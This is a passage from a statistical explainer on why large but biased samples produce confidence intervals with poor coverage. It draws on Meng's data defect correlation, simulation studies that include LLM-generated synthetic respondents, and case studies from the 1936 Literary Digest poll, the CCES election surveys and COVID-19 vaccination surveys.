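|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250,000 | 100 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 92% |
| 1 million | 400 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 83% |
| 4 million | 1,600 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 2 | 48% |
| 16 million | 6,400 | 2.5 | 0.6 | 4 | 2% |

Coverage falls sharply as the population grows, as the law of large populations implies, but the cause here is the larger samples in the larger states. The bias is 2.5 points in every row, and coverage would fall in the same way if a pollster took samples of these four sizes in a single state.

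The survey statistician Roderick Little raised this objection in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in 2023. Ricottone's notes on the article, also titled *The “Law of Large Populations” Does Not Herald a Paradigm Shift*, summarise Little's alternative. Little writes the bias as (1 − f) times the difference between the average of the people in the sample and the average of the people outside it. This is the nonresponse identity with the whole unsampled population in place of those who refuse. In a poll f is close to zero, so the bias is almost equal to that difference, and the error depends on n and hardly at all on N. Little concludes that ρ cannot be a constant of nature. If the difference between the two groups stays the same, ρ has to shrink as the population grows.

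*Modern Polling*, the opening chapter of a book that builds on Meng's framework, takes the opposite view, stating that errors are "directly proportional" to population size when willingness to answer depends on the opinion itself. By the formula, the error grows with the square root of N, and only if ρ and n stay fixed. In that case, a poll of 1,000 people would have twice the bias in a state of 16 million as in a state of 4 million.

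The bias might increase somewhat with population size. The chapter compares poll respondents to the tallest 1% of Americans, and if polls really reached the most willing people first, the most willing 1,000 of 16 million would be a more extreme group than the most willing 1,000 of 4 million. But the bias would be only about 9% larger in the larger state if willingness followed a normal distribution and support for a candidate rose steadily with it. Little's account is the better guide to polls that interview similar numbers of people in different places.

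This is hard to settle with data from real elections, because national surveys tend to interview more people in larger states. In the 2024 survey, the sampled fraction was roughly the same from state to state, so errors that grew with √N would look the same as errors that depended only on n. Meng also leaves open whether the average of ρ² could in practice shrink with N, but more slowly than the 1/N rate of random sampling.

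### When size does help

A sample can overcome poor selection by including most of the population. The middle factor of Meng's formula, √((1 − f)/f), is 1 when the sample is half the population and falls to zero as the sample approaches the whole population. The table shows this effect for a correlation of 0.05, which is large for a poll but very weak by the standards of other fields.

| Share of the population in the sample | √((1 − f)/f) | Effective sample size |
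|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.9 | 4 |
| 20% | 2.0 | 100 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 400 |
| 80% | 0.5 | 1,600 |
| 99% | 0.1 | 39,600 |

With this correlation, a sample of half the eligible American voters of 2016, about 115 million people, would be no more accurate than a random sample of 400. In lecture slides, the biostatistician Thomas Louis works out the same case for a population of 50 million, where a self-selected web sample needs at least 10 million people to be more accurate than a simple random sample of 100.

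In Little's version of the bias, a larger sample reduces the bias much only when it includes a large share of the population. If people in the sample and people outside it differ by 4 points, the bias is 3.96 points when the sample includes 1% of the population, 2 points at 50% and 0.8 points at 80%. Election polls include a far smaller share. A poll of 100,000 would include 0.04% of eligible Americans, and its bias would be 99.96% of the difference between the two groups.

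Government registers can cover most of a population. American unemployment insurance records, for instance, cover more than 90% of the workforce, though they leave out federal employers. Meng's work on the formula began when an agency asked him whether to trust a 5% survey or an administrative dataset covering 80% of the population. He later worked through Louis's version of the question, which compared a 1% random survey with a 60% response rate to a self-reported register covering 80%.

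Whether the register or the survey is more accurate depends on both ρ and the sampled fraction. After nonresponse the survey includes 0.6% of the population, so its middle factor is 12.9, compared with 0.5 for the register. The register is therefore more accurate as long as its correlation is less than about 26 times the survey's. If similar people stay out of both, the two correlations should be of similar size, and the register is then much more accurate.

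Meng also considers a survey with much better selection than the register. He supposes that nonresponse has raised the survey's correlation to five times its typical value under simple random sampling, which gives 0.00026 for the 2016 electorate. The register then gives the more accurate estimate if its correlation is below 0.0068. All the correlations he had found in state-level data from the 2016 election were smaller, so he would still trust the register. If the register covered only half of the population, the threshold would drop to 0.0034, which is within the range he had found, and he would no longer be confident in it.

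The survey in this comparison covers 0.6% of the electorate, or about 1.4 million people. The register does much better against a poll of ordinary size. With a correlation of 0.005, a register covering half of the voters has an error of 0.25 points in a close race, while an unbiased poll of 1,000 people has a standard error of 1.6 points.

### Why Meng calls it a paradox

Meng calls the failure of large biased samples the big data paradox. Some object that it isn't a paradox, and he agrees that it isn't one mathematically. He compares it to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds in every subgroup can reverse when the subgroups are combined. Neither involves a contradiction, but both surprise people whose intuition comes from simpler cases.

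The faulty intuition here comes from statisticians, who have taught generations of students that population size doesn't matter and that the margin of error shrinks with the square root of the sample size. Meng blames his own profession for spreading the first rule without its "warning label", that it applies only when the sampler strictly controls who gets into the sample. By "big data" he means large datasets whose selection nobody controls or understands. A large sample with the same data defect correlation as a good random survey doesn't have this problem, and he says that nothing beats it.

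## What simulations show

The coverage formula requires the bias and the standard error. When an estimate comes from weighting or a statistical model, often neither can be worked out with algebra. Statisticians then simulate a population whose true value they know, survey it many times and count how often the interval contains that value. These simulations confirm that coverage falls as the sample grows if the bias stays fixed. In some simulations, the bias shrinks faster than the intervals narrow, so coverage rises instead.

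### How a coverage simulation works

Take the earlier example of a candidate with 50% support whose polls centre on 52%. A simulation of her polls has six steps:

1. Fix the truth at 50%.
2. Draw a biased sample. For a poll of 1,000, the computer generates 1,000 random answers, each with a 52% chance of favouring the candidate.
3. Compute the estimate and its 95% interval as a pollster would, without using the true value.
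4. Score a hit if the interval contains 50%.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times. The share of hits estimates the coverage.
6. Start again with another sample size.

In 1,000 simulated polls of each size, about 760 of the intervals from polls of 1,000 people would contain the true value, but only about 20 of those from polls of 10,000 would.

The share of hits has its own chance error, called the Monte Carlo standard error, because the number of repetitions is finite. It follows the same formula as a poll's standard error, √(c(1 − c)/repetitions), where c is the coverage. For a coverage of 95%, it is 0.7 points with 1,000 repetitions and 1.5 points with 200, so 200 repetitions are enough to distinguish 76% from 95%, but not 94% from 95%. Morris and colleagues reviewed 100 articles with simulations from the 2015 volume of *Statistics in Medicine*, and 93 of them did not mention this error.

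The result also depends on the population the researcher sets up. Some simulations generate it entirely from equations, as *Statistical Inference with Nonignorable Non-Probability Survey Samples* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) does for 20,000 people. Others take the people from a census and simulate only who votes and who answers the survey. *A Unified Bayesian Model for Voter Turnout Estimation* (Niitsoo, Rebane and Jüristo, 2026) does this with 867,608 eligible voters from an Estonian census table. Still others treat a large survey as the population and draw small samples from it as the polls, as *Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates* (Kim, 2026) does with 8,675 respondents to a Korean survey.

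Researchers can choose the bias in an invented population and see exactly what it does. Samples drawn from real survey data include differences between people that nobody designed, but Morris and colleagues point out that using a single dataset usually tests only one situation.

### A wrong centre and a wrong width

Morris and colleagues compare three hypothetical methods to show why sample size matters in such tests. The first is unbiased but noisy. The second is less noisy but has a bias that does not change with sample size. The second method has the smaller root mean squared error up to about 60 observations, and the first does beyond that. The second method's coverage falls as the sample grows, because its intervals "zero-in on the wrong value". The third method's bias shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so its coverage stays at a constant level below 95%.

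Simulations that measure the coverage of a biased method should use several sample sizes. With a 2-point bias, coverage is 93% for polls of 100 but 2% for polls of 10,000, so a simulation that used only polls of 100 would not show the drop.

An interval can miss the truth because its centre is off or because it is too narrow. To separate the two, Morris and colleagues propose bias-eliminated coverage, the share of intervals that contain the average of the simulated estimates instead of the true value. If this share is 95%, the intervals have the right width, and any shortfall in ordinary coverage comes from bias.

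Suppose the pollster with the 2-point bias also leaves out the noise that weighting adds. Marist published a design effect of 1.82 for its New York survey, which would make the true standard error 1.35 times the one the pollster uses. The table gives the coverage of the pollster's intervals, their bias-eliminated coverage, and the coverage after the pollster corrects the width.

| Respondents | Coverage | Bias-eliminated coverage | Coverage with the right width |
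|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 84% | 85% | 94% |
| 1,000 | 69% | 85% | 84% |
| 10,000 | 7% | 85% | 16% |

The mistake in the width lowers bias-eliminated coverage to 85% at every sample size. In the small poll, correcting the width brings coverage almost to 95%. In the poll of 10,000, even intervals of the right width miss the truth five times out of six.

Morris and colleagues warn against treating bias-eliminated coverage as a measure of quality in its own right, because a method whose intervals never contain the truth can still score 95% on it. They also note that coverage can be low because the estimated standard error is right on average but varies too much from sample to sample, or because the estimates don't follow the bell curve that the interval assumes.

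### Biases that stay and biases that fade

Kim's experiment, published in November 2026, includes both kinds of bias. It uses the Korea Media Panel Survey, whose respondents reported whether they used eight services, such as YouTube, messenger apps and AI services. Kim divides the respondents into 14 groups by sex and seven age bands, and takes each group's weighted share of users in the full survey as the truth. Kim draws samples of 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 people, 200 times at each size, and uses ten methods to estimate every group's share from each sample. Kim registered the design and the predictions in advance.

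A sample of 800 has about 57 people per group, and a sample of 50 has three or four. Simple group averages are very noisy at these sizes. A multilevel model reduces the noise by estimating all the groups together, so that each age band's estimate draws partly on the others. In Kim's experiment it was the most accurate of the methods that used only the sample. With 100 respondents it did as well as simple averages would with about 384. Its average error fell from 8.8 points at 50 respondents to 3.0 points at 800. Over the same range, the coverage of its 95% intervals fell from 85.8% to 81.9%. (The coverage figures are for all eight services and the errors for the six that the survey had also asked about in 2023.)

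The 4-point fall is modest, but it is larger than the computational noise. Kim computed each interval from two separate runs of the fitting algorithm, and coverage typically differed between the runs by 0.2 points and never by more than 2.5. The study's explanation is that more data narrow the intervals while the error built into the model stays the same. The model adds a sex effect and an age effect for each group, on a transformed scale. It has no term for, say, women in their seventies using YouTube less than those two effects together would predict, and adding respondents does not correct that omission.

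A second bias may also contribute, because the model counts every respondent equally while the true values use the survey's weights. The weighted and unweighted values differ by 2.0 points on average and by 13.3 points at most. Kim does not claim to know how much of the shortfall comes from each source.

The misses were concentrated where almost nobody or almost everybody used the service. Kim sorted the groups and services into quarters by how close the true share was to 0% or 100%. At a sample size of 100, the multilevel intervals had 68% coverage in the quarter closest to those limits and between 92% and 96% in the middle quarters. This resembles the earlier case of a bias that varies from poll to poll, and it may be one reason coverage fell by only 4 points when the sample grew sixteenfold.

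Kim had predicted that coverage would be worst in the smallest samples. The prediction held in six of the twelve combinations of method and test. It held for methods that start from a guess at each group's share and update it with the sample. One starts from the average over all groups, and others start from answers that a language model generated. When Google's Gemini generated the answers, coverage of the 95% intervals rose from 62% at 50 respondents to 79% at 800.

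The formula for these estimates shows why coverage can rise. If y of the n respondents in a group use a service, and the starting guess g counts as much as κ respondents, then

estimate = (y + κg) / (n + κ)

The bias is the error of the guess multiplied by κ/(n + κ), where n is the group size and κ is the number of respondents the guess counts as. In large groups the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n, which is faster than the 1/√n at which intervals narrow. If the guess is 14 points off and counts as 10 respondents, the bias is 10 points in a group of 4 people and 2.1 points in a group of 57. The interval in the larger group is still about half as wide as in the smaller one, so coverage improves.

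This works only if the sample includes people from the group. When Kim left one group at a time out of the sample, the estimates that started from a language model's answers were off by 14.4 points for the missing group, whether the sample had 50 respondents or 800. With no respondents from a group, the estimate for that group is just the starting guess. Polls have the same problem with people they can never reach.

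When Kim drew samples from the 2024 survey and compared the estimates with the 2025 survey, every method's coverage fell as the samples grew. The multilevel model's coverage fell from 69% at 50 respondents to 52% at 800. Habits and the survey's membership had changed between the two surveys, and interviewing more people in 2024 could not have revealed changes that came later. A poll taken weeks before an election has the same weakness if opinions move in the final days.

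### Surveys in which the answer affects who responds

Kim draws samples at random from the survey, so a person's use of YouTube doesn't affect whether they are sampled. In political surveys, people's opinions are often related to whether they respond. An August 2026 study by Niitsoo and colleagues simulates this for voter turnout. In their simulated Estonia, about half of eligible voters vote and about 21% are willing to answer a survey. Voters are more willing than non-voters, and some non-voters who respond say they vote.

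These settings produce a very large bias. Ignoring differences between demographic groups, about 88% of respondents would report voting when turnout is 50%. Real surveys have a smaller gap of the same kind. In a telephone poll around Estonia's 2023 election, 91.6% of respondents said they had voted or would vote, while turnout was 70.7% after adjustments to match the census.

Niitsoo and colleagues used each of five models to estimate the turnout of every demographic group from surveys of 1,000 people. The table shows the coverage of the models' 90% intervals, first for groups defined by one trait, such as an age band, and then for groups defined by two, such as an age band within a region. The widths are averages, in percentage points.

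| What the model uses | Coverage, one trait | Width | Coverage, two traits | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey only | 3% | 13 | 6% | 17 |
| Official turnout by region only | 97% | 19 | 93% | 54 |
| Survey, shifted afterwards to match official turnout | 93% | 19 | 92% | 23 |
| Survey and official turnout together | 91% | 4 | 77% | 10 |
| Survey, official turnout and a model of who responds | 96% | 4 | 90% | 10 |

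The survey-only model adjusts the sample to the census, but it assumes that voters and non-voters within a demographic group are equally likely to respond. Its intervals for one-trait groups are more than three times as wide as those of the last two models, yet they almost always miss the true value because their centres are off by more than any plausible margin of sampling error. Adding official turnout moves the estimates to about the right level. The survey then shows how turnout differs between groups within a region, which the official totals do not.

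Niitsoo and colleagues computed coverage only for surveys of 1,000, so this experiment does not show how coverage changes with sample size. They also used only 11 simulated datasets, and all the groups in one dataset share much the same bias, so there are far fewer independent trials than intervals. Chance could explain the difference between 91% and 96%, but not a coverage of 3%.

The last model in the table also has an advantage it would lack in practice, because its equations for who responds are the same ones that generated the data. When Niitsoo and colleagues added some extra people to the survey purely by chance, 5% contamination was enough to remove the model's lead in accuracy over the simpler models. With data from the 2023 election, its estimates showed that voters were more willing to respond only when that expectation was built into it beforehand. Under neutral assumptions, its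 most likely value for the relationship between voting and willingness to respond was zero, and its turnout estimates were nearly the same as those of the model without the selection equations. All the models that use official turnout need figures that do not exist until after the election.

### Coverage when the selection model is correct

Liu and colleagues used simulations to test how coverage changes as the sample grows when the model of who takes part is correct. Each of the 20,000 simulated people has three traits and a yes-or-no answer. Whether a person volunteers for the survey depends on two of the traits and on the answer itself. The third trait affects the answer but has no direct effect on volunteering, which allows the method to separate the two. A second, random sample of 1,000 or 2,000 people records the population's traits but not the answers. The researchers ran each setting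 500 times.

In one scenario, people who would answer yes are less likely to volunteer. The true share of yes answers is 58%, but among 500 volunteers it is about 29%. In a version with 2,000 volunteers, the true share is 57% and the volunteers' share is about 32%. Standard adjustments assume that people with the same traits are equally likely to volunteer whatever their answer. They leave the estimate 11 to 13 points too low with 500 volunteers and about 11 points too low with 2,000.

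In the opposite scenario, people who would answer yes are more likely to volunteer. The raw average is about 6 points too high, and the same adjustments increase the error to about 12 points. The two traits and the answer bias the average in opposite directions, so correcting only for the traits removes an error that had partly offset the error from the answer.

When the method accounts for how people's answers affect whether they volunteer, the bias is at most about 1 point. Liu and colleagues tried three versions of this method, and the 95% intervals contained the true value 90.4% to 92.2% of the time with 500 volunteers and 92.8% to 95.4% of the time with 2,000. The Monte Carlo standard error with 500 simulation repetitions is about 1 point, so the shortfall with 500 volunteers is more than simulation noise, while most of the results with 2,000 are consistent with 95%.

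Bias explains little of the shortfall in coverage at a sample size of 500, since it is at most about a tenth of the standard error. The estimated standard errors were also close to the actual spread of the estimates. That leaves the subtler causes on Morris and colleagues' list: estimates that do not quite follow a bell curve, or standard errors that vary too much between samples. Both usually matter less as the sample grows, which is why coverage rises here.

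The method's drawback is its very wide intervals, which averaged 30 to 48 points from end to end with 500 volunteers and 21 to 35 points with 2,000. A simple random sample of 2,000 would give an interval about 4.4 points wide. With 2,000 volunteers and a reference sample of 2,000, the most precise version was about as accurate as a simple random sample of 73 people.

Liu and colleagues also applied the method to a Spanish survey about mood during the COVID-19 pandemic. Of 584 volunteers recruited through online advertisements, 43.9% reported a good mood. One version of the method estimated the population share at 30.6%, with a standard error of 14.1 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 3% to 58%. The estimated effect of mood on taking part was smaller than its standard error, so the data were compatible with no effect. The researchers kept mood in the model because psychological studies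 have found that a good mood makes people more cooperative. In a real survey, unlike in a simulation, researchers have to assume that the selection model is correct, and the interval does not include the chance that it is wrong.

### When extra answers cost almost nothing

The expense of interviewing people limits how far a biased poll can shrink its margin of error. That limit disappears when a language model produces the answers. Researchers describe an imaginary person to the model, ask it to answer a survey question as that person would, and repeat this with as many imaginary people as they like. They can make the chance error as small as they want, but the difference between the model's average answer and the public's average answer remains.

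In Kim's experiment, Gemini and EXAONE, a model from the South Korean company LG, each answered as about 8,200 invented Koreans, or nearly 600 in each of the 14 groups. With that many answers, the standard error of a group's share is at most about 2 points, but the actual errors averaged 13.7 points for Gemini and 14.4 for EXAONE. Simple group averages from 50 real people, three or four in each group, had an average error of 13.0 points, and those from 800 real people had an average error of 4.7.

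Part of the error arose because the invented people were all at least 19 years old. The "teenagers" were therefore all 19, while the real survey's group started at age 10. More answers from the same invented people could not fix this.

Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, ask how many answers a researcher should draw from a language model. In their example, 40% of people would answer yes to a question, but the model answers yes 60% of the time. In one simulated run, the interval was too wide to be useful with up to 6 answers, and it no longer contained 40% from about 18 answers on. By the coverage formula, half of the usual 95% intervals miss the true value at 23 answers, and 98% miss it at 100.

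The proposed solution is to limit the number of simulated answers, based on questions that real people have already answered. For each of these calibration questions, the researcher draws simulated answers and builds an interval from the first answer, the first two, the first three and so on. At each size, the researcher calculates the share of questions for which the average human answer lies outside the interval. For a 95% interval, the researcher picks the largest size for which this share is at most 2.5% at that size and all smaller ones, then draws that many simulated answers to the new question.

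The limit is 2.5% instead of 5% because the average human answer comes from a sample and is slightly off. Suppose an interval lies entirely above the true value. The human average is about equally likely to fall on either side of the truth, and if it falls below, it is outside the interval too. The count therefore includes at least about half of the real misses, so a 2.5% limit on the count keeps the real miss rate to about 5%.

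Stopping early does not by itself give 95% coverage, because with any bias the usual interval has less than 95% coverage at every sample size. Huang and colleagues therefore also widen the intervals by a factor of √C, with C = 2 in their experiments.

For the question with the 20-point gap, the normal approximation shows that an interval with C = 2 reaches 95% coverage only with 7 answers or fewer, and with 7 it extends 51 points on each side. Raising C to 20 lets the researcher draw about 300 answers and keep 95% coverage, with an interval that extends 25 points on each side. However large C is, the half-width can't fall below 20 points at that coverage, because the interval has to reach from the language model's average to the public's.

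Huang and colleagues prove that the rule works for any language model, though a bad one gets wide intervals. For a 95% interval, the guarantee is that coverage is at least about 95% minus √(2/m), where m is the number of calibration questions. This comes to about 86% with 231 calibration questions, as in one of their experiments, and approaches 95% as m grows. The guarantee is also an average over questions. If the language model's answers are far from the public's on a few topics, its intervals may miss on those topics nearly every time while the average remains at 95%. The guarantee also assumes that the new question comes from the same pool as the calibration questions.

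The rule was tested on eight language models released between 2022 and 2025, using two sets of questions. The first had 385 questions from Pew's surveys of American opinion, each with at least 400 human responses. The second had 412 school mathematics questions, each with answers from at least 100 students, and the language model had to imitate a pupil who might get the answer wrong. Each of 100 trials used three fifths of the questions to choose the number of simulated answers and the rest to check the intervals. For target miss rates of 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%, the estimated miss rates were close to or below the target for all eight models.

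The chosen numbers of answers were small. Huang and colleagues divide each by C and interpret the result as the number of real people that the language model is worth. On the opinion questions, the highest value was about 58, for OpenAI's GPT-4o, or about 116 answers. On the mathematics questions, the values were around 20 or lower for every model. Newer language models may imitate people better, and the rule would then allow more answers.

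The rule also did not choose needlessly small numbers. For GPT-4o on the opinion questions, the chosen number was within 25% of the largest number that would have worked on the held-out questions in at least 95 of the 100 trials.

This is possible because the calibration questions show how far the language model's answers usually are from those of real people. Pollsters have fewer such checks, since they learn how far off their estimates were only when an election result, a census or an official count gives the true value.

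## Large surveys checked against a known answer

Researchers have checked several very large surveys against election results and, during the COVID-19 pandemic, against official vaccination records. The errors were often tens or hundreds of times the margin of sampling error. Not all of the error comes from who took part, because some respondents were undecided, some were not going to vote, and some may have answered untruthfully.

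### The Literary Digest poll of 1936

The *Literary Digest*, an American weekly magazine, had correctly predicted the winner of every presidential election from 1916 to 1932 by mailing postcard ballots. In 1936 it mailed about 10 million, mostly to names from telephone directories and car registration lists, and about 24% of recipients returned them. The final returns, which the website History Matters reprints, gave 1,293,669 votes to the Republican Alf Landon and 972,897 to President Franklin Roosevelt. The magazine did not weight or adjust these figures.

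Roosevelt received 42.9% of the poll's ballots for the two major-party candidates, but he won 62.5% of the two-party vote in the election. The simple formula gives a sample of 2.27 million a margin of sampling error of 0.06 points. The actual error was 19.6 points, which is about 300 times as large and about the error that a simple random sample of six voters would typically have.

The pollster George Gallup, who had predicted the winner correctly, blamed the mailing list. He argued that during the Depression, people with telephones and cars were richer than average and more likely to vote Republican. Textbooks repeated this explanation for decades. Lusinchi (2012), in *"President" Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll*, tested it with a poll that Gallup's organisation took in May 1937. Interviewers asked people how they had voted, whether they had received a *Digest* ballot and whether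 they had returned it. After weighting the answers to match known totals, Lusinchi found that 54% of people with a car or a telephone had voted for Roosevelt. If everyone on the mailing list had replied, Roosevelt would have had 56.6% of the ballots, and the magazine would have named the right winner.

By this estimate, the list caused 5.9 points of the error and nonresponse caused the other 13.7. About 76% of the people on the list did not reply, and support for Roosevelt was 18 points higher among them than among those who did. Multiplying the nonresponse rate by that gap gives the nonresponse error (0.76 × 18 = 13.7). About a third of Landon's supporters returned their ballots, compared with a fifth of Roosevelt's.

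The split between error from the list and error from nonresponse is uncertain. In 1988, the political scientist Peverill Squire analyzed the same 1937 poll without weights and attributed 11 points to the list and 7 to nonresponse. In that poll, 64% of the people who had received a ballot said they had returned it, far more than the true 24%, so Lusinchi's result depends heavily on his weights. But Squire also found that Roosevelt would have led if everyone who received a ballot had returned it.

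The magazine's editors had already seen this problem in 1932, when they noticed that too few ballots were coming back from Democrats in Massachusetts and Rhode Island. They correctly predicted that Roosevelt would win both states, even though their own figures showed him losing. In 1936 they again thought that their figures overstated the Republican share in the two states, but they still expected the Republican to win both, and he lost both.

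### State samples in the 2016 election study

The Cooperative Congressional Election Study, an online survey that academic political scientists run with the polling company YouGov, had 64,600 respondents in 2016. Meng compared its samples from the 50 states and the District of Columbia with the election results. He left out the survey's weights to measure the bias in who took part. He also used only the 35,829 respondents whom the study had matched to official voting records, so he didn't have to guess who would vote. This left an average of about 700 people per state.

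The usual 95% intervals contained Hillary Clinton's actual share in 26 of the 51 contests and Donald Trump's in only 3. Those three were the District of Columbia, Hawaii and Vermont, the reliably Democratic places with the lowest turnout, and even there the intervals barely included his share.

Meng then tested whether the errors, divided by the standard error of a simple random sample, grew with the number of voters in a state. He compared the logarithms of the two quantities. By the law of large populations, the slope should be 0.5 if the data defect correlation has the same non-zero average in every state. It should be zero if people's choice of candidate is unrelated to whether they take part. For Trump the slope was 0.44, with a standard error of 0.09, close to 0.5 and about five standard errors from zero. At his average correlation of about −0.005, the error is 6 standard errors in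 a state with 1.4 million voters, such as Oklahoma, and nearly 19 in California, where 14 million people voted. Since the study interviewed more people in larger states, the slope does not separate the effects of population size and sample size.

For Clinton the slope was 0.15, with a standard error of 0.16, which is consistent with zero, but half of her intervals still missed the true value. The samples overstated her share in Republican states, understated it in Democratic states and were about right in swing states, so her average correlation was close to zero. A bias that varies around zero should still make the standardized errors grow with sample size. Hers may not have grown because the swing states, where her errors were smallest, include several of the largest states.

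The 2016 errors in Clinton's and Trump's shares were not equal and opposite because the survey also let people say they were undecided or preferred another candidate. Trump's share can therefore be too low partly because some of his eventual voters had not yet named him.

### The 2024 study and the undecided

The survey, now called the Cooperative Election Study, interviewed 60,000 adults around the 2024 election. YouGov built the sample by drawing people from census data on American adults and matching each one to the most similar member of its panel. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, repeated Meng's analysis on these data, again without weights. The survey's weights use the 2024 election result, so weighted shares would agree with it whatever the bias.

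Among all respondents, the average correlation across states was −0.0044 for Trump and close to zero for Kamala Harris. Among respondents with a voting record, it was −0.0030 for Trump and 0.0013 for Harris. The bias for Trump was only slightly smaller in the second group, where the root mean squared error of his state shares was 12 points instead of 13. If 55% of respondents had a voting record, as in 2016, the smaller sample alone would shrink his correlation from −0.0044 to −0.0033 with no change in the bias.

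The largest samples again missed by the most standard errors. Among confirmed voters, Trump's estimated share in California and Texas was more than 10 standard errors from the result, while the intervals for Vermont and Wyoming contained the result. The slope was less consistent than in 2016. Among all respondents and among likely voters, it was close to 0.5 for Trump and close to zero for Harris. Among confirmed voters, the group Meng had used, Trump's slope was no longer consistent with 0.5, nor Harris's with zero.

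Chooi also calculated effective sample sizes for Trump's share. Texas's 4,222 respondents were equivalent to a simple random sample of 19 people, and Wyoming's 88 to one of 17. In every state, the effective size divided by the sampled fraction is about 51,600, which is 1/0.0044², so the calculation uses one common correlation for all the states rather than each state's own error. Texas's effective size is larger than Wyoming's only because the survey reached 3.7 of every 10,000 voters in Texas and 3.3 in Wyoming. The reduction from actual to effective size is 99.55% in Texas and 80.6% in Wyoming because Texas had 48 times as many respondents.

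Chooi estimates that the study would need about 130,000 respondents in Pennsylvania, instead of 2,503, to reach an effective size of 1,000 there. This assumes that the correlation would stay at 0.0044 as the sample grew. But if the study recruited the additional respondents in the same way, the effective size would remain near its current 18.

Part of the bias comes from how the calculation treats people who chose neither main candidate. About 13.2% of respondents answered "Other", "Won't vote" or "Not sure". They all count in the denominator of Trump's share, but the official result excludes nonvoters, and unsure respondents may have voted for him. When Chooi counted all the "Not sure" answers (2,999 out of 50,396) as Trump votes, Trump's shares rose but were still consistently too low.

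That test includes people who won't vote in the denominator. To see how much this matters, suppose the race is tied, there are no minor candidates, and the survey gives Harris exactly her true 50%, as her near-zero correlation suggests. Trump then gets 36.8%. The table shows his share under four ways of counting the other answers, with the accuracy ceiling for each error.

| Treatment of other answers | Trump's share | Error (points) | Accuracy ceiling |
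|---|---|---|---|
| Keep them all in the denominator | 36.8% | −13.2 | 14 |
| Give every "not sure" to Trump | 42.8% | −7.2 | 48 |
| Count only people who named Trump or Harris | 42.4% | −7.6 | 43 |
| Give every "not sure" to Trump and drop the rest | 46.1% | −3.9 | 164 |

Counting only the people who chose one of the two removes about two fifths of the error and triples the effective sample size. This is the fairest comparison with an election result, unless there is reason to think the undecided voted heavily for one side. Even if all of them did, as in the last row, a bias of almost 4 points remains.

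The data on confirmed voters suggest a larger remaining error. Their correlations imply that Harris's share was about 5 points too high and Trump's was 12 points too low. Counting only those two candidates would still leave Trump about 9 points too low. So answers other than Harris or Trump probably account for between a quarter and two fifths of the measured bias, and the effective sample sizes of 17 and 19 are too low by a factor of two or three.

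With a bias of 7.6 points, an estimate from a sample the size of Texas's would be about 9 standard errors from the truth, and its interval would almost always miss. With a sample the size of Wyoming's, the estimate would be 1.3 standard errors away, and its interval would contain the truth nearly three times in four.

### Vaccination in the United States, 2021

Vaccination surveys ask about a past event, so they have no undecided voters, and their results can be checked against official records. In 2021 three surveys regularly asked American adults whether they had received a COVID-19 vaccine. The largest, run by the Delphi group at Carnegie Mellon University, had about 250,000 respondents a week. *Leveraging 13 million responses to the U.S. COVID-19 Trends and Impact Survey* describes how Facebook invited a random sample of its active adult users each day through their news feeds. The Census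 Bureau's Household Pulse Survey had about 75,000 respondents. A poll by the news site Axios and the polling company Ipsos had about 1,000 in each wave, all from an online panel that Ipsos recruits by postal address.

Bradley and colleagues compared the three surveys with the counts published by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). By May, the Facebook survey overestimated the share of adults with at least one dose by 17 points and Household Pulse by 14. Harvard Gazette's *Vaccination surveys fell victim to big data paradox Harvard researchers say* (2021) gives the Facebook estimate as 70% and the CDC figure as 53%. By the simple formula, the margins of sampling error were about 0.2 points for the Facebook survey and 0.4 for Household Pulse, so the actual errors were roughly 85 and 40 times as large as those margins.

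The Axios-Ipsos intervals, with a margin of about 3 points, contained the CDC's figure in 10 of 11 waves, but 11 waves are too few to establish 95% coverage. Intervals with only 76% coverage would do at least as well about one time in five. The poll's estimates were 1.4 points too high on average between February and mid-May, and 4.2 points too high at worst. A constant bias of 1.4 points would give 85% coverage with 1,000 respondents and practically none with 250,000, so the poll's good coverage depended on its small size as well as its careful recruitment.

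Being small was not enough, however. Two of three other smaller surveys that Bradley and colleagues examined also missed the CDC's figures.

### Vaccination in India

The Delphi group's survey also ran in other countries. In *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) compared the Indian version with India's national vaccination records from May to September 2021. They did the same for a telephone poll by the Indian polling organisation CVoter, and repeated the American comparison for a similar stage of the vaccination campaign. The margins in the table come from the simple formula, and the other figures come from the study.

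| Survey | Respondents per week or wave | Margin of sampling error (points) | Average error (points) | Average data defect correlation | Median effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, United States | 250,000 | 0.2 | 11.6 | 0.0073 | 15 |
| Axios-Ipsos, United States | 1,000 | 3.1 | 1.4 | 0.0001 | 859 |
| Facebook, India | 25,000 | 0.6 | 36.8 | 0.0038 | 2 |
| CVoter, India | 2,700 | 1.9 | 14.3 | 0.0005 | 9 |

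The Indian Facebook survey put the share of vaccinated adults at 71% on average over the period, when the true average was 35%. Only 40% of Indian adults were active on Facebook, and 76% of those were men. Of the respondents, 84% were men, and weighting reduced this only to 66%, compared with 52% of all adults. The weights did not adjust for education, and 74% of the weighted sample had been to college, compared with 13% of the population.

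The data defect correlation was about half as large in India as in the United States, although the error was three times as large. The same bias gives a smaller correlation when the sample is a smaller part of the population, and the Indian survey reached about one adult in 45,000 each week, compared with about one in 1,100 for the American survey. Ranking the two surveys by this correlation would therefore wrongly suggest that the Indian estimates were more accurate.

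The CVoter poll looked representative. Its weighted sample matched the census on sex, age, education and the share living in rural areas, and 55% of the people it approached took part, slightly more than the 50% for Axios-Ipsos. But it overestimated vaccination by at least 6 percentage points every week, more than three times its margin of error, so the usual intervals would have missed the true rate every time. Yang and colleagues think this was probably because people who agreed to an interview differed from those who refused in ways that the four traits didn't capture.

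### The designers' reply

Reinhart and Tibshirani, who ran the American Facebook survey, agree that it overestimated vaccination, but they object that it was not meant to measure the overall level. The Delphi group started it in April 2020 to give early warning of local outbreaks, and the survey needed a large sample to detect changes in individual cities and counties. It worked well for that purpose. For much of the pandemic, the share of respondents who knew someone ill nearby rose and fell from state to state in line with official case numbers, more closely than some indicators based on records of doctor visits.

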